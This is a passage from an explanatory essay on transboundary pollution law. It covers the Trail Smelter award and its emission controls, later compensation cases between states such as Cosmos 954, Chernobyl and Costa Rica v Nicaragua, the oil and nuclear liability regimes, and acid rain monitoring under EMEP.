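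The tribunal's order was stricter than its general rule. It required the smelter to refrain from causing "any damage" through fumes in Washington for which one private person could recover from another in a US court. The damage did not have to be serious, and the tribunal provided for compensation even if the smelter obeyed all the controls. This is close to strict liability and goes further than the due diligence that states owe under the customary rule today. But the tribunal made payment depend on a further agreement between the governments on how to handle claims.

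### How the controls worked

During the trial period two scientists, Reginald Dean and Robert Swain, supervised studies of the valley's air with balloons, aircraft and new instruments. They concluded in their 374-page final report that in calm early mornings the gas rose about 400 feet above the stacks and spread out in a layer. When the sun warmed the ground, the air turned over and the gas came down along the whole valley at once. Recorders gave little or no warning of this, so the only protection was to emit less before it happened. In winter the gas more often drifted slowly down the valley, taking two to eight hours to reach Northport, so a recorder near the smelter could give useful warning.

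The permanent controls combined air monitoring with limits on emissions. The tribunal kept a recorder at Columbia Gardens, between Trail and the border, which sent its readings automatically to the smelter's smoke control office. It kept others at Northport and, at least until the end of 1942, at Waneta on the Canadian side of the border. It set hourly limits on sulphur emissions that varied with the season, the time of day, the wind and the turbulence of the air.

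Turbulence mattered because gusty air disperses gas. An instrument near the stacks measured it over each half hour, and the readings were rated on a scale: below 75 was bad, 75 to 149 fair, 150 to 349 good, and 350 or more excellent. A wind counted as favourable if it blew at five miles an hour or more, had persisted for 30 minutes and did not come from the western sector between north and southwest, as a northwest wind does.

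From April to September, the limits in tons of sulphur an hour were:

| Time of day | Bad turbulence, unfavourable wind | Bad, favourable | Fair, unfavourable | Fair, favourable | Good, unfavourable | Good, favourable | Excellent, any wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 3 a.m. | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 a.m. to 3 hours after sunrise | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 hours after sunrise to 3 hours before sunset | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
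| 3 hours before sunset to sunset | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Sunset to midnight | 3 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 11 |

Suppose it is ten o'clock on a summer morning and the sun rose at five. The turbulence score of 100 is fair, but the northwest wind is unfavourable. The limit is six tons of sulphur an hour, and the smelter is emitting exactly that.

Suppose the Columbia Gardens recorder then shows 0.32 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two 20-minute periods in a row. During the growing season, two consecutive readings of 0.3 or more with an unfavourable wind required the smelter to cut its emissions by four tons an hour. It must now go from six tons an hour to two and stay there until the recorder shows 0.2 or less for three consecutive periods, which takes at least an hour.

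If it started to rain, a separate rule called for a cut of two tons, because gas was more likely to do harm in wet weather. Only the larger cut applied, so the smelter could continue at two tons. If the turbulence score fell to 60 while the readings were still high, the smelter would have to shut down completely.

The limits were looser outside the growing season. At midday with bad turbulence and a favourable wind, for example, the smelter could emit eight tons an hour instead of six, and the four-ton cut applied only after three consecutive readings of 0.5. In any season, the company also had to keep emissions below the limits when prudent operation required it.

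Seven weeks after the award, Dean and Swain pointed out that the zero in the table, read literally, would often force the entire smelter to close, because small amounts of gas always escaped from the furnaces. They had meant the limits to apply only to untreated gas from the roasting plants, where most of the sulphur came off. The three arbitrators confirmed this reading in a letter to both governments.

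These limits mainly controlled when the smelter emitted sulphur. The highest limit, 11 tons an hour, was about twice the smelter's average rate in 1940. Total emissions fell because the company captured sulphur. In 1940 the plant's processes produced 416 tons of sulphur a day as sulphur dioxide, more than the plant had released in 1930, but the company captured 289 tons of it. Monthly emissions had fallen by about 60 percent over the decade.

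Business conditions affected emissions as well as legal pressure. Emissions fell to 3,400 tons a month in 1932, partly because of the Depression, and doubled to 6,800 by 1935 as business recovered. They fell again after the company added more equipment in 1936 and 1937, while the case was under way. Captured sulphur could be used in commercial products such as ammonium sulphate, a fertiliser, and the market affected how much gas the company treated. Even so, the dispute probably made a large difference, since the company began its main investment while the Commission was investigating. The company reported spending $10 million on the first works, more than 20 times the $428,000 that Canada paid in damages.

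### Inspection, amendment and a rejected penalty

Investigators from either government could inspect the smelter at all reasonable times, so the United States did not have to rely on Canada's word. They could also enter land in Washington that the smoke had allegedly damaged. The company had to keep its weather records and send both governments a monthly account of its sulphur. The United States had to help Canada obtain access to any instruments on American soil.

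From 1943, either government could ask to change or suspend the controls. If the other refused, each would appoint a scientist, and the two would decide. If they disagreed, they would choose a third as chairman. If they could not agree on a chairman, the president of the American Chemical Society would appoint one, so neither side could block a change just by refusing to help choose the third scientist. The scientists' decision would bind both governments. But the procedure still assumed that each government would appoint its own scientist and obey the decision.

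The United States had proposed a more automatic rule, under which a fixed sum would fall due whenever a recorder showed more than a certain concentration for a certain time. The tribunal refused because it thought this would "unduly and unnecessarily hamper" the smelter.

Under the proposal, the company would have paid for some gas that hurt nobody. In 1938 the Northport recorder measured up to 0.66 parts per million, yet the tribunal found no proof that fumes injured crops or trees at any time between October 1937 and October 1940, and it rejected a US claim for $34,807 for that period. But automatic payments would have spared the United States having to prove injury, which it failed to do for many of its claims. Under the system the tribunal chose, the United States could recover up to $7,500 a year for monitoring, but only if both governments agreed that damage had occurred, and never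 more than the damage was worth.

### How much the case proves

The tribunal did not have to decide whether Canada was responsible for the smoke because, as it said in 1938, Canada had "assumed by the Convention an international responsibility" for the damage. Canada had also agreed to the tribunal itself, to the four questions put to it, and to carrying out its answers. The case is therefore weak evidence that an unwilling government will accept such a duty.

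The choice of law further weakens the award as a precedent. The tribunal drew its rule from decisions of the US Supreme Court, which, unlike an international court, does not need the defendant state's consent to hear a case. However, Canada accepted American law willingly, telling the United States in 1934 that it would be "entirely satisfied" with the principles American courts applied to such matters.

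Scholars disagree about the award's value as a precedent. The American lawyer Alfred Rubin, in *Pollution by Analogy* (1971), argued that it could not support the broad rule others had built on it. John Knox, who later became the UN's first special rapporteur on human rights and the environment, called its procedure flawed in a 2006 essay subtitled "The Wrong Tribunal, the Wrong Parties, and the Wrong Law". Murray's history *The Trail Smelter Case* (1972), by contrast, presents it as the first air pollution case before an international tribunal and a precedent used in later disputes. In his textbook on international environmental law, Philippe Sands treats the award as a decisive moment for the field but thinks its influence has exceeded its strict authority.

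The defenders can draw two good arguments from the award. Canada never questioned the general principle that a state must protect other states from injurious acts within its jurisdiction. The tribunal also held that Canada had a duty under international law "apart from the undertakings in the Convention", so it did not rest its conclusion on consent alone. Courts and governments later adopted the principle as custom, which matters more to its present authority than whether the tribunal had enough support for it in 1941.

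Sands's view seems the most accurate. The award is weak evidence of what the law was in 1941, because the tribunal cited no international pollution case. It is much better evidence that two states can limit a spillover without closing the activity that causes it, provided they have agreed to let a tribunal decide.

The physical facts also made this an easy case. Only one smelter was operating in the valley, since the American smelter at Northport had been closed for years, and its fumes affected only one neighbouring country. Even so, the experts disagreed about the cause of the damage, and the tribunal needed more than two years of experiments before it could set permanent limits. If there had been ten smelters in three countries, the tribunal would also have had to divide the blame and the emissions cuts among them.

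The two countries were friendly, and the tribunal remarked that an American company might one day harm Canadian interests in the same way. Because each country could imagine being the victim, both governments had a reason to want a rule that they could accept from either side of the border. Even so, they rarely used the method again. They have referred only one other major air pollution problem to the Joint Commission, in the area of Detroit and the St. Clair River, and they dealt with acid rain through a 1991 agreement.

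### The river and the American courts

The smelter also put slag, the glassy waste left after smelting, into the Columbia River. The United States complained about this to the tribunal in the 1930s but produced no evidence of damage. Canada argued that the convention covered only fumes. The tribunal left the question open, and the discharges continued until the mid-1990s. By then the smelter had put nearly ten million tons of slag into the river, and much of it had washed into Washington.

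In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered the company, by then called Teck Cominco, to study the contamination, but the company did not comply. The next year Joseph Pakootas and another member of the Confederated Tribes of the Colville Reservation, whose land borders the river, sued in a US federal court to enforce the order. The State of Washington joined them. They relied on the Superfund law of 1980, which makes those responsible for hazardous waste pay to clean it up.

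Teck argued that an American statute could not govern what a Canadian company did in Canada. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected this argument. It held that the relevant event was metals leaching from slag that had come to rest in the United States, so the court was applying American law to a domestic problem. In 2018 it upheld a judgment that Teck was liable and owed the tribes more than $8 million for their investigations and legal fees, the kind of costs that the arbitral tribunal had refused to award the US government.

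In 2014 the plaintiffs added claims about metals that had fallen from the smelter's smoke. The Government of Canada (2015) intervened in support of Teck. It argued that the 1941 controls were still in force and were the only means of resolving disputes over the smelter's air emissions. It noted that neither country had ever asked to change them and that no claims had been made under them since 1950. Canada wanted the two governments, rather than an American judge, to deal with the matter, but it did not ask for immunity for the smelter. In 2016 the appeals court dismissed the air claims, holding that waste settling out of the air was not a "disposal" under the statute.

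The absence of claims since 1950 is poor evidence that the smoke was harmless. The hourly limits covered only sulphur. *Expert Opinion of Paul B. Queneau*, a report prepared for the litigation, added up the metals that the smelter had reported releasing into the air between 1958 and 2002, and found at least 7,359 tons of lead and 49 tons of mercury. Northport residents' worries about their health led Washington officials to begin a study of the smelter's pollution in 1992, in which the state's Department of Ecology took part. But a resident could not start a claim under the 1941 award, because compensation required an agreement between the two governments.

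This helps explain why the tribes went to an American court, where they could sue without either government's permission and without proving that Canada had failed to supervise the smelter. For the same reasons, a source state will usually prefer talks between governments, in which it can refuse to agree. Canada did negotiate over the river, and diplomatic notes exchanged in 2004 and 2006 led to a settlement agreement on studying the contamination.

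The tribes could sue because the defendant was a company. If the Canadian government had run the smelter, it could have claimed sovereign immunity, the rule that generally protects a country from being sued in another country's courts. Even with a company as defendant, the tribes would have needed a Canadian court to enforce the judgment if the company had owned nothing in the United States and refused to pay.

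## What injured states and people have recovered

Canada paid the United States $428,000 over the Trail smelter, including the $78,000 that the tribunal awarded in 1938. States have seldom paid one another for cross-border pollution since then, and the sums have mostly been small. The table covers five disputes from the past half-century, as well as Covid-19. Lawyers have argued about China's responsibility for the pandemic, but no state has brought a case against another over it.

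| Harm | Forum | Sum claimed | Sum paid | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout in Australia from French nuclear tests | ICJ, without France's participation | None; Australia asked for the tests to stop | None | 19 months from filing to judgment (1973–1974) |
| Radioactive debris in Canada from the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 | Diplomatic talks | C$6.04 million | C$3 million | 3 years 2 months from crash to settlement (1978–1981) |
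| Fallout abroad from the Chernobyl reactor | None | No state filed a claim | None | Not applicable |
| Herbicide drifting from Colombia into Ecuador | ICJ, then a settlement | No total in the application | $15 million | 5 years 5 months from filing to settlement (2008–2013) |
| Channels that Nicaragua dug in a Costa Rican wetland | ICJ | $6.7 million, plus interest | $378,891, including interest | 7 years 4 months from filing to payment (2010–2018) |
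| Covid-19 outside China | None between states | No state filed a claim | None | Not applicable |

### The French tests and their victims

Australia sued France in May 1973 over its above-ground nuclear tests in the South Pacific. It asked the International Court of Justice to declare further tests unlawful and order France to stop, but did not ask for money (International Court of Justice 1974, quoting Australia's application). France did not attend the hearings, maintaining that the Court plainly had no jurisdiction. The Court issued an interim order against tests that would drop fallout on Australia, but France held more tests in 1973 and 1974.

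After Australia sued France over fallout from its atmospheric nuclear tests, French leaders announced that those tests were over. The judges held by nine votes to six that Australia's claim "no longer had any object", according to the International Court of Justice's summary of the judgment, *Nuclear Tests Case* (1974), so they never decided whether the fallout was unlawful. Australia got what it wanted, but the lawsuit may not have been the reason, since France was also under diplomatic pressure and could move its tests underground.

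People who lived near the test sites in Algeria and French Polynesia had to wait much longer. France passed a compensation law in 2010, half a century after its first test. By late 2026 it had recognised and compensated only 1,545 people, according to a statement by the French branch of an anti-nuclear campaign in LABRATS's *France Pass Landmark Legislation* (2026). On 1 December 2026 the French parliament widened the scheme, which could cost €2.3 billion over 10 to 20 years (Boursorama's *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie et en Polynésie*, 2026). The government had tried and failed to rewrite the bill that day (LCP's *Indemnisation des victimes d'essais nucléaires*, 2026).

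These payments come from a national law, and no foreign government obtained them. Mereana Reid Arbelot, one of the members French Polynesians elect to the French parliament, led the inquiry that preceded the new law, whereas Australians living under the fallout had no representative in that parliament.

### Cosmos 954 and the Space Liability Convention

States have mostly refused strict liability for themselves, but they accepted it for falling spacecraft. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object is "absolutely liable" for damage the object does on the ground. The injured state presents its claim through diplomats, and if talks fail, either side can call for a claims commission. The award is binding only if both states have agreed to that.

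Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern and western Canada on 24 January 1978. In its statement of claim, reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), Canada said that all but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some of them lethally so. Canada also complained that the Soviet Union gave no warning and was slow to answer questions about the reactor.

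The search and clean-up cost Canada almost C$14 million, but it claimed only C$6,041,174.70. *After the Fall*, an article in a McGill University law journal, explains that Canada left out what it would have spent on the same staff and equipment anyway and asked for no interest. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half of the claim and 21 percent of the full cost.

The settlement mentions neither liability nor the convention. LegaCarta's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* counts the settlement as the only use of the convention's liability rules up to 2005. *The “Liability Convention” in a Clash with Practice* argues that the settlement did not really apply them. But the convention probably helped Canada, because the Soviet Union had already accepted the principle that a launching state pays, and the two governments only had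 to agree on a figure.

### Why no state claimed for Chernobyl

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in April 1986 spread radioactive material across the northern hemisphere. In *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006), the nuclear lawyer Julia Schwartz reports estimates that the accident cost hundreds of billions of dollars over two decades. The Soviet Union belonged to no nuclear liability treaty, so foreign victims had no treaty right to compensation.

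In May 1986, legal experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* mentioned Trail Smelter, Corfu Channel and Cosmos 954 as possible precedents but thought that crucial differences made recovery unlikely. Without a treaty, a claimant would have had to show that the Soviet government had failed to take due care, and to find a court whose jurisdiction the Soviet Union had accepted.

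On 10 July 1986 Britain formally reserved its right to claim compensation from the Soviet Union, and a minister said that any claim would have to wait until the damage was known (Hansard 1986, the record of the UK Parliament). Ten years later, another minister said the government had decided it was "unrealistic to expect the Soviet Union to honour such claims" (Hansard 1996). By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia and Ukraine were considering joining a liability convention that would not have applied to past accidents. Governments with their own reactors may also have been wary of setting a precedent that could be used against them.

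The affected states paid instead. Britain had given its farmers £12,085,311 by the end of 1995, according to Hansard (1996). In Germany, about 300,000 people claimed compensation from the federal government under a national law that covers accidents at foreign reactors.

### Herbicide on the border of Ecuador

Between 2000 and 2007, Colombia sprayed herbicide from aircraft on coca crops near its border with Ecuador. Ecuador sued in the ICJ in March 2008, saying the spray had drifted across the border and seriously harmed people, crops, animals and the environment. The two governments settled on 9 September 2013. Ecuador withdrew the case five days before the hearings were due to start, according to EcoAméricas' *Colombia, Ecuador reach aerial-spray accord*.

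Colombia agreed to pay $15 million for development projects in the border region and to limit its spraying. According to the International Court of Justice's *Aerial Herbicide Spraying* (2013), Colombia would not spray from the air within an exclusion zone along the border, and a joint commission would check whether spray from outside the zone was still reaching Ecuador. IPS's *Ecuador-Colombia Settlement Won’t End Spraying* (2013), citing a copy of the agreement, reports that the zone was 10 kilometres wide for the first year and could then shrink to five and later two, provided scientists found no effect on Ecuador. Colombia also had to give ten days' notice of where and when it would spray near the border.

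Ecuador's foreign minister, Ricardo Patiño, said the country's settlement with Colombia over aerial herbicide spraying achieved much more than a judgment could have, because a court would hesitate to impose such detailed limits on a sovereign state. The Trail Smelter tribunal did impose such limits, but only because Canada had agreed in advance to carry out its decisions.

Farmers were less satisfied. Daniel Alarcón, who led a federation of peasant organisations on the border, told IPS that the governments had left them "high and dry". His federation counted about 15,000 families in the affected area. The money would have come to $1,000 a family if divided equally, but the agreement assigned it to public projects. The governments kept the terms secret at first, and Colombia's Congress never voted on them.

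### What a damaged wetland is worth

Costa Rica's claim against Nicaragua led to the ICJ's first award for environmental damage and only its third award of compensation of any kind, according to the case note *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area*. The Court had already ruled in 2015 that Nicaragua violated Costa Rica's sovereignty, so the wrong was closer to trespass than to pollution escaping from Nicaragua. But the case shows how the Court values environmental damage in money, in this instance damage to a wetland where Nicaragua had dug channels.

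In the International Court of Justice's *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018), Costa Rica and Nicaragua agreed that the damage covered 6.19 hectares but disagreed about its value. Costa Rica valued it at $2.9 million, including restoration. It added up the timber, carbon storage, flood protection and other benefits that it said the land would have provided over 50 years, taking some of its prices from studies of wetlands and forests in other countries. Nicaragua used the $309 per hectare that Costa Rica pays its own landowners each year to protect habitat, or about $1,900 a year for the whole site. Over the 20 to 30 years that Nicaragua thought the land needed to recover, with future payments discounted at 4 percent a year, the total was at most $34,987.

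The Court made an overall assessment instead of adopting either method. It awarded $120,000 for the loss of environmental benefits and $2,708 for restoration, together about 4 percent of what Costa Rica had claimed under those headings. It found no proof that the wetland had lost any capacity to prevent floods or erosion. Costa Rica also received $236,032 for expenses such as monitoring flights and a dyke, and $20,150 in interest. The Court refused compensation for officials' ordinary salaries because Costa Rica would have paid them anyway.

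Nicaragua paid in full on 8 March 2018, more than three weeks before the deadline, according to ESCR-Net, a human rights network. Albania, by contrast, refused to pay the £843,947 that the ICJ ordered it to pay Britain in 1949 for the warships damaged by mines in the Corfu Channel. The two countries settled the debt in 1992 for $2 million.

Iraq paid much larger sums for its 1990 invasion of Kuwait. The UN Security Council required the payments and took the money from Iraq's oil revenue. The commission that handled the claims had paid out $52.4 billion by the time it finished in January 2022. It awarded about $5.3 billion of the roughly $85 billion that governments claimed for environmental damage and related costs. Iraq owed the money because it had started an unlawful war, and it had little choice about paying because it had lost that war and the Council controlled its oil exports.

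### Covid-19

The harm from Covid-19 far exceeded anything in these cases. Miller's *Pandemic as Transboundary Harm* mentions perhaps 20 million deaths and many trillions of dollars in costs. Miller argues that China might have breached the no-harm principle if a regulatory failure in China caused the pandemic. The article takes the Trail award as its model, including the requirement of clear and convincing evidence. Any compensation would take into account how much the affected states had worsened their own losses.

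Miller leaves it to states that might bring a claim to prove that China was at fault. Other scholars, including Sophie Capicchiano Young and Chimène Keitner, have questioned whether China is liable or whether a claim would be practical. A claimant would have difficulty proving causation even with full access to the evidence in Wuhan, because every government made its own choices about testing, travel and hospitals. The claimant would also need China's consent to bring the case before an international court.

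The American state of Missouri sued China in US federal court over COVID-19. Sovereign immunity defeated its claims about the outbreak itself, but in 2025 a judge ordered China, which took no part in the case, to pay about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment.

### How an oil spill gets paid for

The tribes downstream of Trail recovered their costs because they could sue a company. Liability treaties formalize this kind of claim. They make one operator strictly liable, which for oil means the tanker's registered owner, and in return they cap what the owner has to pay. The owner must carry insurance up to the cap, and a shared fund covers some of the damage above it. Some proposals for AI compensation funds copy this design.

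The Maltese-flagged tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany on 12 December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. To be compensated, French fishermen and hotel owners had to show only that the oil had caused their losses, not that Malta had inspected the ship badly or that the owner had been careless.

The 1992 Civil Liability Convention, the treaty then in force, capped the owner's liability at 3 million special drawing rights (SDR, a unit based on several major currencies) for the first 5,000 tons of the ship's gross tonnage, plus 420 SDR for each further ton. The *Erika* measured 19,666 tons, so the cap was 3,000,000 + (14,666 × 420), or 9,159,720 SDR. This came to about €12.8 million, which the ship's insurer provided.

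The damage was many times greater, so most of the money had to come from the 1992 Fund, one of the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea finance the Fund through a levy. The Fund could raise total compensation to a maximum of 135 million SDR, then about €185 million.

Claims officers feared at first that the available money would not be enough, so they paid each claimant only half of the approved amount. The French government and Total, the oil company that owned the cargo, agreed to be paid after everyone else. By April 2003 the Fund could pay the other approved claims in full. It eventually received about 7,100 claims for €389 million. Together with the insurer, it paid €130 million on about 5,900 of them.

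French courts later found that Total had been reckless in approving the ship, which removed the company's protection under the treaty. They ordered Total and other defendants to pay about €200 million in damages, including some for harm to nature that the Fund doesn't cover.

The cap hurt claimants much more after the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002. Spain's Supreme Court later put the losses at more than €1.4 billion. The owner's share and the Fund made €171.5 million available, about 12 percent of that. Governments raised the limit to 203 million SDR in 2003 and created a supplementary fund that brings the total to 750 million SDR, or roughly $1 billion. More than 120 states belong to the 1992 Fund, but only about 30 have joined the supplementary one.

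The oil treaties also give member states an unusually good way to make reluctant shipowners carry insurance. A member state must require proof of insurance from any large tanker that enters its ports, even one from a country that never joined, so an owner who refuses loses that trade.

### Why nuclear liability is weaker

Nuclear liability treaties have a similar design to the oil spill treaties. The plant's operator is strictly liable, usually up to a cap, and must have insurance or other financial security. But victims of a nuclear accident must usually sue in the country where the reactor stands, while victims of an oil spill can sue where the damage occurred. Any money beyond what the nuclear operator pays also comes mainly from governments, whereas oil companies finance the oil funds.

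The caps are small compared with the damage a major accident can do. The revised Paris Convention, which covers mostly western European countries, has required cover of at least €700 million per accident since 2022. The revised Vienna Convention, which is open to countries worldwide, sets a minimum of 300 million SDR. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, the plant's owner paid more than 10 trillion yen (well over $60 billion) in compensation, with large loans from the Japanese government. The Paris Convention's minimum would have covered roughly 1 percent of that.

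Membership in the main nuclear liability conventions is also patchy. China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets, had joined none of them by 2025. Three lawyers at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear safety, noted in the volume by the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency that other countries have less reason to join when the main nuclear states stay out.

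Governments agreed on warnings much more quickly than on compensation. They negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months of Chernobyl, and it came into force the month after they adopted it. The convention that creates an international fund for nuclear damage dates from 1997 but took effect only in 2015, and no major accident has yet tested it. The difference in speed fits the pattern in the court cases, where procedural duties proved firmer than duties to limit or pay for harm.

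### Treaties that never took effect

Governments have tried to extend operator liability to other industries, mostly without success. None of the following agreements was in force at the end of 2025.

| Agreement | What it covers | Support by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| London convention on seabed oil (1977) | Offshore oil wells | Six signatures, no ratifications |
| Geneva convention on dangerous goods (1989) | Transport by road, rail and inland waterway | One party, Liberia |
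| Lugano Convention (1993) | Dangerous activities in general | Nine signatures, no ratifications |
| Basel liability protocol (1999) | Shipments of hazardous waste | About a dozen of the 20 parties it needs |
| Kiev Protocol (2003) | Industrial accidents that pollute shared rivers and lakes | One of the 16 parties it needs, Hungary |
| Antarctic liability annex (2005) | Environmental emergencies in Antarctica | Still lacked some of the 28 approvals it needs |
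| Hazardous cargo convention (1996, revised 2010) | Chemicals and other dangerous cargo at sea | Eight of the 12 states it needs |

Only the hazardous cargo convention was close to taking effect. It takes effect 18 months after enough states join, and too few had joined by mid-2025, so it could not take effect before about the start of 2027.

The Lugano Convention was the most ambitious of these agreements, and no government ratified it. It covered almost any dangerous activity and set no international cap on liability, which made the cost hard to predict or insure. Conditions were more favourable for the oil treaties. Governments had seen what a large spill could do when the *Torrey Canyon* was wrecked off England in 1967. Shipowners already insured one another through mutual associations, and the importers who would pay the levy were easy to find. Port inspectors can also turn away an uninsured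 tanker, but there is no similar checkpoint for a factory on a river.

### The 2006 principles on allocation of loss

The International Law Commission turned this approach into general advice in 2006. Its principles on the allocation of loss cover cross-border harm from hazardous activities, even where the source state took due care. Each state should ensure that victims get prompt and adequate compensation. It should make the operator liable without proof of fault, require insurance or another financial guarantee and, where appropriate, require an industry fund. If these measures fall short, the source state should ensure that more money is available.

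Under the principles, foreign victims should also have the same access to the source state's courts as its own citizens. The farmers downwind of a well-run smelter could then sue the company across the border without having to persuade their own government to take up the case.

The principles are not binding. The Commission wrote "should" in the provisions on compensation, though it used "shall" in some others, such as the one on promptly notifying affected states of an accident. The General Assembly took note of the principles, as it had of the 2001 articles on prevention. A state therefore cannot bring a claim just because another has ignored the principles.

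Governments have several reasons to prefer operator liability. The operator controls the danger, earns the profit and can add the cost of insurance to its prices. A claim against a company causes less diplomatic trouble than an accusation against a government. Operator liability also lets useful but dangerous industries continue. Pemmaraju, who was special rapporteur when the Commission adopted the principles, records that its 1996 working group wanted liability regimes to facilitate, not prohibit, activities that mostly benefit society.

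Governments also favor the arrangement because it protects their own budgets, which is a less creditable reason. If a regulator ignores a dangerous plant for years, the operator's insurer pays up to the cap and the government may pay nothing. Under the principles, the source state should help when the money runs out, but victims have no right to demand it.

### Which cases are missing

A state can withdraw its consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction and so keep later claims against it out of that court. France withdrew its general acceptance in January 1974, while the nuclear tests case was still pending. In November 2012, after losing part of a maritime dispute with Nicaragua, Colombia left the Pact of Bogotá, a Latin American treaty that lets members sue one another at the ICJ. Ecuador's herbicide case against Colombia continued only because Ecuador had filed it earlier. The record of cases therefore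 probably makes states look more willing to pay than they are, since those least willing can stay out of court.

Settlements distort the record in the other direction. Two governments can agree on a payment without publishing it, or describe it as aid. In 1955 the United States gave Japan $2 million after fallout from a hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. It called the payment *ex gratia*, meaning that it admitted no legal duty to pay. Historians know of this payment because the case was famous, but nobody can say how many smaller ones went unrecorded. An affected state with strong evidence may also settle early, so the cases that reach judgment may be the harder ones.

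Lists of claims between states also leave out private lawsuits. In 2009 an oil well in Australian waters leaked for more than ten weeks, and Indonesian seaweed farmers blamed the oil for ruining their crops. Indonesia did not take Australia to an international court, but the farmers sued the well's operator in an Australian court. In 2022 the company agreed to pay them A$192.5 million, several times the total of all payments in the table of inter-state disputes.

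### Whether the payments deter or compensate

Claims between states are too rare and too small to deter much pollution on their own. Suppose a smelter will do $100 million of damage across the border, and filters costing $40 million would prevent it. If the affected state has a one-in-four chance of recovering half of its loss, the source state's expected payment is $12.5 million. A government that considered only that payment would not order the filters, even though they would save the two countries a combined $60 million. These figures are invented, but they may well overstate what an affected state would recover. Costa Rica recovered about 5 percent of its claim, and the countries that received fallout from Chernobyl recovered nothing.

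The largest harms have been compensated least. The Soviet Union paid half of Canada's claim over the crash of its satellite Cosmos 954, but paid nothing abroad for Chernobyl, which cost many thousands of times more. A government can easily pay C$3 million, but it will resist a claim that could bankrupt it, and the affected states know this. The ICJ said in 2025 that a state in breach owes full reparation, but a state facing a ruinous bill has the strongest reason to refuse a court's jurisdiction.

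Some disputes changed behaviour, mainly through the limits attached to the payments. Colombia stopped spraying near the border for at least a year under the agreement, and the Trail smelter had to follow hourly limits on its emissions. For a neighbour who still lives next to the source, such limits are often worth more than the payment.

Operator liability gives companies a more regular reason to be careful, since insurers can charge more for a badly run ship. But the cap on liability weakens that incentive. The *Erika*'s owner was liable for €12.8 million however much oil came ashore, and the Fund's levy depends on how much oil a company receives, not on how safe its tankers are. Large tanker spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, the industry's spill-response body, but double hulls, better navigation and stricter port inspections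 probably explain more of that decline than liability does.

The case for these schemes as a source of compensation is much stronger. After the *Erika*, thousands of people received money without proving that anyone had been careless or asking their government to confront Malta. The scheme worked because the damage was small enough for the Fund to cover most approved claims, and because governments could measure the oil arriving at each terminal and charge the companies that received it. Governments have no comparable way to charge each laboratory or animal market for its risk of starting a pandemic.

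## Acid rain agreements and measured emissions

Norway and Sweden never claimed compensation from the countries whose sulphur acidified their lakes. They pressed for an agreement to cut emissions, which became the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution of 1979. Its negotiators added a footnote stating that it contains no rule on state liability for damage. Acid rain therefore provides little evidence about compensation. It is a much better test of whether states change their behaviour, because European governments have been reporting their emissions and measuring the pollution that falls on their territory for more than 40 years.

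### How sulphur and nitrogen cross borders

Power stations and factories that burn coal or oil release sulphur dioxide. Engines and furnaces produce nitrogen oxides, and manure and fertiliser give off ammonia, which also contains nitrogen. The wind carries these gases until they reach the ground in rain or as dry gas and particles. They acidify soils and lakes. The nitrogen also feeds grasses and algae, which crowd out other plants.

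*A Tale of Two Collectives*, a 1994 working paper by Murdoch and Sandler, reports that sulphur can stay in the air for 15 minutes to seven days, and nitrogen oxides for two to eight days. On average, sulphur lands closer to its source. In 1980, power plants and industry released about 85 percent of the sulphur, while vehicles released more than half of the nitrogen oxides. A government can regulate a few hundred chimneys more easily than millions of drivers, so sulphur emissions are easier to control.

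The convention has its own monitoring programme, EMEP. Governments estimate their emissions, mainly from fuel use and livestock numbers, and report them each year. Stations across Europe measure what is in the air and rain. For 2020, 33 parties submitted measurements from 173 sites (Fagerli, Benedictow and colleagues, 2022, *Transboundary particulate matter, photo-oxidants, acidifying and eutrophying components*).

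EMEP's scientists use a computer model of the atmosphere to estimate which country the nitrogen in rain came from, because a rain gauge cannot identify its source. They run the model with every country's emissions and the year's actual weather. Then they cut one pollutant from one country by 15 percent, run the model again and see how much less lands in each place. Multiplying the difference by 100/15 gives an estimate of that country's whole contribution. They make a small cut instead of removing all the country's emissions because pollutants react with one another, and a large change would distort the chemistry.

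Gauss, Nyíri and Klein (2024) used this method for the Baltic Sea in *Contributions of emissions from different countries and sectors to atmospheric nitrogen input*. Germany emitted 295,000 tonnes of nitrogen as nitrogen oxides in 2021, and about 5 percent of such emissions, or roughly 15,000 tonnes, reach the Baltic. In the model, a 15 percent cut in Germany's emissions would therefore reduce the amount reaching the sea by about 2,200 tonnes, and multiplying that by 100/15 gives Germany's full contribution of roughly 15,000 tonnes. Ammonia from Germany adds another 21,000 tonnes, bringing the total to 36,000 tonnes, nearly a fifth of the 191,000 tonnes of nitrogen that the sea received from the air that year.

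The same arithmetic for four countries gives these approximate results, in thousands of tonnes of nitrogen:

| Country | Emitted as nitrogen oxides | Share reaching the Baltic | Emitted as ammonia | Share reaching the Baltic | Total reaching the Baltic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 27 | 11% | 58 | 19% | 14 |
| Germany | 295 | 5% | 425 | 5% | 36 |
| Poland | 180 | 7% | 238 | 6% | 27 |
| Russia (the part within the model's area) | 987 | 0.8% | 1,037 | 0.3% | 11 |

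Denmark emits about 4 percent as much nitrogen as Russia but puts more into the Baltic, because it lies on the coast. Cutting a tonne of nitrogen emissions in Denmark benefits the sea about 30 times as much as cutting a tonne in Russia.

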